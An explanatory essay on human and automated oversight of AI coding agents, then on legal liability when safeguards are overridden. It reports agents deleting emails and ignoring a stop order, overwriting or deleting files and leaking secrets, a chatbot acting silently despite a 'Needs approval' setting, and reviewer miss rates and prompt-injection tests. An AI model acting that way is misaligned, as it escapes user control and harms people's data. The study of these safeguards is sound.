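A coding agent combines a language model with tools for working on a computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model chooses a first step. A program called the harness carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. A session may take hundreds of steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tool. Built-in tools read, write and search files, and the harness can check each use of them. The shell tool runs any command the programmer could type, with the programmer's access to the machine.

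Some steps can do harm that never shows in the finished code, such as deleting personal files, sending a password to another computer or changing a live database. The harness can pause before a step and show a permission prompt, which the programmer accepts or refuses. Products differ in when they ask. Three of the six agents that Zhong and colleagues compared asked by default before changing a file in the project.

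Programmers who don't want to answer every prompt have several alternatives:

| Option | What happens when the agent wants to run a command | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent waits for the programmer's answer | Constant interruptions |
| Standing rules | The harness allows or blocks commands that match a rule, and asks about the rest | A broad rule lets dangerous commands through too |
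| Sandbox | The command runs in a closed-off area with access only to chosen files and networks | It blocks some legitimate work and doesn't protect files inside the area |
| Automated reviewer | A second model allows or blocks the command | The model makes mistakes, and users can't easily see how it decides |
| Skip all checks | The command runs at once | No protection |

Most products offer more than one of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules.

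### How people use the options

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive in practice. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any command to run without a prompt.

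Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret, because someone who once clicked the button for a harmless test command counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The share of sessions that start with the checks bypassed, 25%, is a better guide to how often people work without them.

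People give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

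Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better supervision. Someone who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people watched no more closely. Many interruptions were also unrelated to danger. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17%.

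Watching an agent also works poorly against harm that takes only a second. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

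A perfectly careful user might approve more than 97% of an agent's requests, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove that nobody is reading them. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous, a user who refuses only those ten approves 99%.

Suppose two users each receive 1,000 permission requests, ten of them dangerous, and each refuses 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. The first user reads every request and refuses all ten dangerous ones, plus 20 that seem unnecessary. The second clicks without reading and refuses 30 at random, which on average stops 0.3 of the ten dangerous requests.

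Anthropic's stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This shows that people are willing to say no to the agent, and Anthropic concludes that they scrutinise plans more than commands. But plans also give users more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, whereas few people care how the agent lists the files in a folder. The same difficulty arose in hospitals, where doctors overrode most allergy warnings and were usually right to. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to plant one that they ought to refuse.

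### The planted command

Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous command in a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The study changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

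The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the reviewer's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to only 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous, so a person checking what the reviewer lets through would catch a smaller share than the testers did overall.

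The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though people who answered that many prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster. Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early in a session.

The test gave each person only one planted command, so nobody could learn from the first to look out for a second. With 1,053 people, chance alone would move the average only between about 12% and 16%. But with one command each, we can't tell whether a seventh of people are careful or everyone is careful a seventh of the time. An employer could look for careful reviewers in the first case, but that would be pointless in the second.

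The testers also had little to lose, since the files weren't theirs and the project didn't matter to them. Programmers are probably more careful with their own work. But even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 54%, well below the reviewer's 89%.

More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. A reviewer that blocked everything would catch every planted command and be useless. Anthropic measured its reviewer's false alarms separately, on different actions. It also makes the reviewer and published the test to explain why it was turning the reviewer on by default. The choice of dangerous commands could easily affect the size of the gap between the testers and the reviewer, so another group ought to repeat the test with its own commands.

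Anthropic also studied real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It had a model judge how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These percentages don't apply to sessions in general, because Anthropic studied only flagged ones. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier projects.

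### Why programmers miss dangerous requests

Programmers' own accounts of how they handle permission prompts are more reassuring than the test. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

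The practitioners described a sensible way to ration attention. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. If the testers had done the same, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Perhaps the practitioners were more careful than the testers, or perhaps they overestimate how often they notice an unusual request, since a programmer has to read at least part of a request to know that it deserves a closer look.

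Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. This may be because programmers have long had routines for reviewing code and will have to answer for it, while a command is only a step towards producing it.

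Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and get more tired of prompts. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

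Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous kinds of action without scrutiny. These developers may be more careful people, but Wu and colleagues point out that a diff gives the developer something concrete to check.

A permission prompt usually shows a command but not its effects, which can depend on files the programmer hasn't seen. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script. The prompt is one short, ordinary line, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. Drivers can check a lane warning by looking at the road, but programmers would have to open the script and read it, perhaps dozens of times a day. As in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, they would have to do this checking alongside their other work.

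People also tend to look at whether the work succeeded instead of how the agent did it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed a fault when it made a visible check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and were still highly confident. Many of the checks they ran were too general to reveal the problem. The experiment was about code, not commands, but a dangerous command resembles a fault that passes the checks, because nothing looks wrong until after the programmer has approved it.

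*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as a changing set of habits that begins when the developer configures the agent and plans the task, and continues through verifying the work. A developer who clicks through prompts may therefore be exercising control in ways the approval rate doesn't measure, for example by keeping the agent away from important files. In Salerno's survey, about half of respondents set limits in advance.

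### Reports of lost and damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to files or had a flaw that would let them. In 207 of these, somebody suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. The agent overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% lost at least some of it for good.

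Weak review by the user played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some involved both). The model's mistakes contributed in 168 reports and harness failures in 218, so users were rarely the only cause.

The 80 reports involving automatic approval aren't enough to show that it is dangerous. They are 28% of the 290 reports, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed. If the same were true of all the agents in the study, automatic approval would be about as common in the reports as in ordinary use. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 harnesses and a longer period, and people don't post about every accident. But the reports can't show how much safer those users would have been with prompts, and the planted commands suggest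 that the difference might be small.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is a file system that holds back the agent's changes until the user has reviewed them all at once, and lets the agent undo its mistakes. In 8 of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in a sandbox first, so that an automated approver can judge the command's actual effects. Neither method can undo a password leak.

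### The two-stage reviewer

Anthropic's automated reviewer is a language model that decides whether an action can go ahead, in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, explains that most actions never reach the reviewer. The agent can read and search files without approval because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, and the programmer can review and reverse those edits later. The reviewer handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

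The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions are to block if in doubt. Only actions it flags go on to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. At both stages the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The reviewer has to decide whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it.

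Anthropic tested each stage on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, only about 1% of blocks would be justified with the first stage alone, as with the detector for rare hazards at the start. With both stages, about 17% would be justified, so five blocks in six would still be false alarms.

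False alarms matter less here than in a car or a hospital because the agent deals with most of them, sparing users thousands of useless warnings. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, usually without the user's help. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user. In the planted test, the reviewer's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

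The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks the agent to tidy up a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it erase the work's history.

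That kind of error supports Wang and colleagues' argument that security depends on what the user intended, that users' instructions are often too vague to make this clear, and that no model can supply information the user never gave. The person at the prompt has that information, but the testers in Anthropic's study still approved most of the dangerous commands, so it is of little use unless the prompt makes them think about it.

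### The new default and its critics

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it, though some got a one-time offer to switch. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

In March, Anthropic had presented the reviewer mainly as a replacement for skipping all checks, and called it "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. But people who skip the checks often chose that setting themselves, so the new default mostly affects those who were still answering prompts. Whether it makes them safer depends on how carefully they reviewed each action. Going by the reviewer's 17% miss rate, users would have to catch more than 83% of overreaching actions to do better. Some probably can, at least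 for a while, but the average tester caught 13.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The change also restores some protection that users had given up. When the reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores rules that would let almost any command run, and the reviewer checks those commands instead.

The day after the August announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads.

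Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. However, even with all checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded only about once in 1,100 attempts against Anthropic's latest models. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but it provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

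In another test of the reviewer, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the company had done more than patch known failures.

Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. This has the advantage of not requiring a person or machine to recognise a dangerous command. But a programmer who wants the agent to fix a live database has to give it access, so a person or machine still has to judge what it does there.

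### Rules written in advance

If people judge badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan tested this on 113 people with no software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

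One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Model decides what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
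| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection, largely because most of the rules left the decision to them. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. No task required private data, so "never" would have been the best rule for it, but only ten of the 35 participants chose that. Participants didn't know in advance what the tasks would require, so choosing to decide case by case was reasonable, but it left them with the same decisions as before. They still felt as much in control as the other groups.

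It's less clear why this group approved a larger share of what they saw. Perhaps people who have set a rule assume that whatever it lets through is acceptable. This group also saw a different selection of actions, because choosing "never" had already removed some. Yan recruited extra people for this group late in the study, but the result was similar without them.

The second group's figures don't measure automated review alone, because the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then allowed nearly half of them. If the model had blocked actions itself, as Claude Code's reviewer does, instead of referring them, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary ones.

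Yan's participants were much better at refusing than Anthropic's testers, even though several of the actions they judged were mild or arguably useful. They made at most 18 decisions and had no other work. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task. A programmer gets far more prompts, in technical language, and almost all are for harmless commands. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but people apparently can judge an agent's requests under good conditions.

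### Control that users can't see

Users also need to know which actions will lead to a prompt. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to a model that users could not inspect or adjust. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

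OpenAI's Codex had a separate setting for automated review, off by default. By contrast, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action by itself without telling the user, such as creating a draft email, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. Skipping the prompt for a harmless draft email probably saves people some pointless clicking, but users who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect the chatbot to ask every time, and might take the absence of a prompt to mean that it had done nothing.

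Salerno and colleagues found a similar uncertainty about refusals. One interviewee had turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. Agents often try another way to do a task after a refusal, which may be what the user wants if they objected only to one command. This user had meant to rule out more than the individual commands, and couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within those limits.

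## Who is liable when a safeguard was off or overridden

When a programmer approves a harmful command or a doctor clicks past a drug warning, the decision is recorded. Some cars also record whether a safety system was on before a crash. If someone is hurt, lawyers can use these records against the user. But the user's employer may have tolerated the behaviour, and the manufacturer may have encouraged it by building a product that warned too often. How the law divides blame among the three affects how each behaves afterwards, including whether manufacturers give fewer, better warnings or just more of them.

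### Negligence, shared fault and defective products

Most claims against a user are for negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. According to Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), a patient suing a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. To meet that duty, the doctor only has to do what a prudent doctor would have done in the same situation.

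The injured person may have been careless too. Under an older rule, called contributory negligence, they got nothing if they were even slightly at fault. Many courts now reduce the compensation by the injured person's share of the fault, so someone who loses €100,000 and was 20% at fault receives €80,000.

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as failing to train or supervise them. Claims against a maker often rely on product liability, where the injured person has to show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, but not that the maker was careless. These are all civil claims for money. The state can also prosecute a person or a company, but must meet a higher standard of proof.

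### Drivers who turned a system off

Drivers can legally turn off many of the safety systems in their cars, and doing so may not matter much in a civil claim. A driver who drifts across the centre line and hits someone is usually at fault for drifting, whether or not lane-keeping was on.

Where it matters that the system was off, civil courts generally require the claimant to show that the system would more likely than not have prevented the crash. Statistics can rarely show this for lane-keeping. The higher of the two estimates from the PARTS data is that steering assistance prevents 18% of injury crashes in which a car leaves the road, so even on that estimate more than four in five would have happened anyway. The claimant would therefore need evidence about the particular crash. A driver who had turned off emergency braking would be in a weaker position, because it may prevent about half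 of crashes into the vehicle ahead.

Crash recorders can show whether a system was on, as they did for the Hondas that Wiacek and colleagues examined. But they don't show why the driver chose that setting. A driver who switched the system off for roadworks ten minutes earlier leaves the same record as one who never wanted it.

Switching off a safety system could also reduce the damages an injured driver recovers from someone else. English courts already do this with seat belts. Since Froom v Butcher in 1976, they have normally cut damages by 25% if a belt would have prevented the injury altogether, and by 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less severe. Extending this to lane-keeping would be harsh, because people hardly ever have a good reason to take off a seat belt, whereas a lane-keeping system can steer the car towards a cyclist. It would also let carmakers leave a bad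 system unfixed while drivers who switched it off received lower damages.

### The steam train at Wootton Bassett

British health and safety law can punish people for switching off a safeguard even if nobody gets hurt. On 7 March 2015, a West Coast Railway Company steam train was approaching a busy main-line junction near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire. Its protection system should have applied the emergency brake if the train passed a red signal. *Members act in West Coast Railway safety failings case* (2016), from 6 Pump Court, a barristers' chambers involved in the case, reports that the driver told the fireman to operate a valve that disabled the automatic braking. The train passed a red signal and stopped across the junction one minute after a high-speed train had gone through.

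Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), prosecuted both the driver, Melvyn Cox, and the company, and both pleaded guilty. The company received a £200,000 fine and had to pay £64,000 in costs, while Cox received a suspended four-month prison sentence (ORR, 2016). According to SHP, Cox, who had 40 years' experience, also had to do 80 hours of unpaid work.

ORR found that the company lacked proper procedures, training and monitoring to stop staff from deliberately misusing the system. Those failings were the company's own offence, regardless of the driver's recklessness. This gives employers a reason to find out whether their safeguards are on before anything goes wrong. Hageland's pilots routinely silenced their terrain alerts, and an airline that could be prosecuted for poor monitoring would have had good reason to check. Because the defendants pleaded guilty, no trial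 tested how much monitoring would have been enough.

### The Tempe operator and Uber

After the crash in Tempe, where Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking and the operator was watching a television show, prosecutors pursued only the operator. In a letter of 4 March 2019, quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2019), the county attorney handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Uber had settled with the family of Elaine Herzberg, the woman who died, according to Fortune (2019).

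The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB had also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators, much as ORR criticised West Coast Railway's. But the British company's offence was exposing people to risk, and American criminal law may have had no equivalent charge. Without the prosecutor's reasons, we can't tell whether she thought Uber's conduct wasn't bad enough or thought the law didn't cover it.

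Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it was reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. An attentive driver would have had time to respond, but it seems less reasonable to expect someone to stay attentive after dozens of uneventful trips along the same route. Uber was better placed than its operator to foresee that lapse and guard against it.

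Taken alone, the outcome gives a company a reason to put a person in the driver's seat whether or not anyone could do the job well, because that person may take the criminal blame. But companies have more than prosecution to worry about. Uber also lost months of testing because of the crash.

### Whether an override counts against a clinician

A jury can hold a pharmacy chain mostly liable when a pharmacist overrides a computer warning. *Overriding a Computer Alert Leads to Liability* (Fink, 2009) describes a man who asked a chain pharmacy to refill his prescription for tramadol, a painkiller, and came back the next day with one for methadone. The computer warned of a possible interaction, but the pharmacist didn't discuss it with him, and he died from the combined effects of the two drugs. The jury put 97% of the blame on the pharmacy chain, 2% on the doctor who had prescribed the drugs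 and 1% on the patient, and awarded his family $6 million.

The ignored warning may not explain the whole 97%. The jury also heard evidence that the pharmacist had increased the methadone dose without asking the doctor. Juries don't have to give reasons, and the chain was appealing when Fink wrote. In another case, a pharmacist admitted under oath to overriding a warning. Pharmacy Times reports that the judge let the jury consider punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, although apparently no court in that jurisdiction had ever supported them against a pharmacy.

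Cases against doctors are harder to find. Ridgely and Greenberg, who left pharmacists out of their search, found practically no case law on drug interaction warnings. One national database of verdicts and settlements held perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against doctors over drug interactions, while a search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000 results. In two other cases, courts found doctors negligent for not considering the warnings in a standard drug reference book. Ridgely and Greenberg think a doctor who ignored the same warning on a screen would be even more likely to lose. They published in 2012, so there may be more case law now.

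In principle, overriding a warning is negligent only if a prudent doctor would have heeded it, and many overrides are sound. But the computer's record helps the patient's lawyer, because it shows that the software warned the doctor about the drug and the doctor went ahead. The jury may never hear about all the useless warnings the same doctor dismissed that year. John Davenport, a physician and lawyer, tells colleagues in Relias Media's *Did you override an EMR's alert?* to be ready to answer that question at trial.

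Typing a reason for the override could help the doctor if the reason is true. But writing that they would monitor the patient and then not doing so is probably worse in court than giving no reason.

### Why low-value warnings stay

Makers of prescribing software have a legal reason to warn too much. If they leave out a drug interaction that later kills someone, the omission is easy to identify. Ridgely and Greenberg report that lawyers cautioned makers about lawsuits over omitted warnings, and that the makers responded with "massively over-inclusive" warnings. The makers' contracts often stopped hospitals from changing the severity of a warning, and many required the hospital to cover the maker's legal costs if a patient sued.

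Suppose a rule about a minor drug interaction produces 100,000 warnings a year, and each takes five seconds to dismiss. That takes about 139 hours of doctors' time and makes them a little less likely to read the next warning. The software's maker bears neither burden, but it could be sued over the one patient the rule might have saved if it removed the rule, so it keeps it.

The important warnings are then harder for the doctor to notice, and the software keeps evidence of every one the doctor missed. *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (Greenberg and Ridgely, 2011) had already called it a paradox that too many warnings could increase doctors' risk of being sued.

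Ridgely and Greenberg give a good reply to the makers' lawyers in a footnote. A patient could argue that a system with more warnings than anyone can read is itself defective in design. They think it is unclear whether warning too much or too little is riskier for a maker. Both risks may be small. When they wrote, no court had applied product liability to computer software, and courts tended to treat the doctor as responsible for the final decision.

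They prefer a shorter list of clinically important interactions that professional bodies agree on. If enough hospitals used it, courts would probably come to expect a prudent doctor to follow it, and makers could drop the other warnings with less fear of liability. They are doubtful about simply protecting doctors from lawsuits, since doctors may not need that protection if the warnings are good, and it may not help if the warnings are bad.

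Daniel (2012) replied in *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support* from the US government office that had funded the work. She agreed that a shared list could help, but expected it to be expensive to keep up to date as medical knowledge changes. She thought the contracts deserved more attention, because a maker that has passed its legal risk to the hospital has less reason to fix bad warnings. That seems right, so shielding makers from lawsuits could worsen alert fatigue. It would be more useful to hold them liable for warnings that nobody can reasonably be expected to read.

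### What mock jurors think of rejecting AI advice

Most malpractice cases settle before trial, so researchers have used hypothetical cases to study how jurors might judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI system. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 with a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

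Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Higher ratings mean the doctor seemed more reasonable:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
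|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed the AI, unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the AI, standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the AI, unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

In the 2020 sample, following the AI's advice added 1.22 points regardless of the dose, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points regardless of the advice. Following the AI therefore had nearly twice the effect of following normal medical practice. By 2023, the effects among Americans had fallen to 0.42 and 0.29 points. German doctors were at least as willing as the public to excuse a colleague who had followed the AI's unusual advice.

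These ratings are not verdicts, and participants gave them without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with each other. Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant thought the doctor's decision could have been reasonable even when the doctor had rejected good advice. Every doctor in the experiment had an AI system, so the results can't show whether a doctor would be safer from liability without one.

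Bernstein and colleagues (2025) did include a case without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that they gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits, one about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain and one about a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

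Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward radiologists. Where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's "all clear" results were wrong. According to Brown University, error rates also helped radiologists who had contradicted the AI. With ordinary warnings too, a jury may well be harsher if it hears only that a doctor ignored an alarm than if it also hears that 99 in 100 such alarms are false. Hospitals that want fair verdicts should therefore record how reliable each warning is, as well as who dismissed it.

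The way radiologists work with the AI also affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research group reused the brain case with 282 people. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's correct result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading made no difference to the patient.

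Radiologists may well catch more errors if they read a scan before seeing the AI's answer, since they have to form an independent opinion. But a hospital could also adopt this practice mainly because it leaves a record. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with the AI. If they go along with its false alarms to protect themselves, patients face unnecessary tests and worry.

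Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because a patient who recovers has no grounds to sue.

### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person barely controlled it. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

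The Tempe case fits her argument fairly well. Uber made the decisions that weakened the car's safeguards, but only the operator, Vasquez, got a criminal record. Vasquez still had some control, though, since she chose to stream a television show.

At Wootton Bassett, the driver himself ordered the safeguard turned off, and the courts punished both him and the company. In the tramadol case, nearly all the blame fell on the pharmacist's employer, which also had the money to pay. So the person closest to the harm doesn't always take the blame alone. Civil law can hold the employer liable fairly easily, and so can a criminal law that makes poor supervision an offence. Elish's argument seems strongest where prosecutors look for one person whose lapse came just before the harm.

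The radiologist experiments show another way the nearest human can end up being blamed. Adding an accurate AI system made people more likely to side against a radiologist who missed the same bleed. That is reasonable if the radiologist dismissed a good warning, but less so if the system had produced dozens of false alarms that week.

An approved permission prompt could likewise serve as proof that the programmer agreed to a command. But Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that a click is poor evidence that anyone weighed the risk. A court that treated a click as full consent would reward makers for asking permission for everything.

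### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make it harder for makers to rely on such a record. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it, the court presumes the product was defective.

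Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator's concentration lapses. A person who stops reading prompts after the fiftieth of the day seems similar, though courts have yet to decide such a case. The preamble also says that a warning can't make a defective product safe, and that makers can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. This creates the opposite incentive to the one Ridgely and Greenberg described. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

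Courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because someone else was also at fault. If a defective car hits a pedestrian while its operator is looking away, the maker owes the pedestrian the full amount and can then try to recover some of it from the operator or the operator's employer. The maker therefore gains much less from being able to blame the operator.

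The directive helps less with coding agents. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs could have a claim. A company that loses its customer database would have to rely on other law, including its contract with the maker. The hospitals' experience suggests the maker may have written that contract to protect itself.

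## Designing human oversight of AI systems

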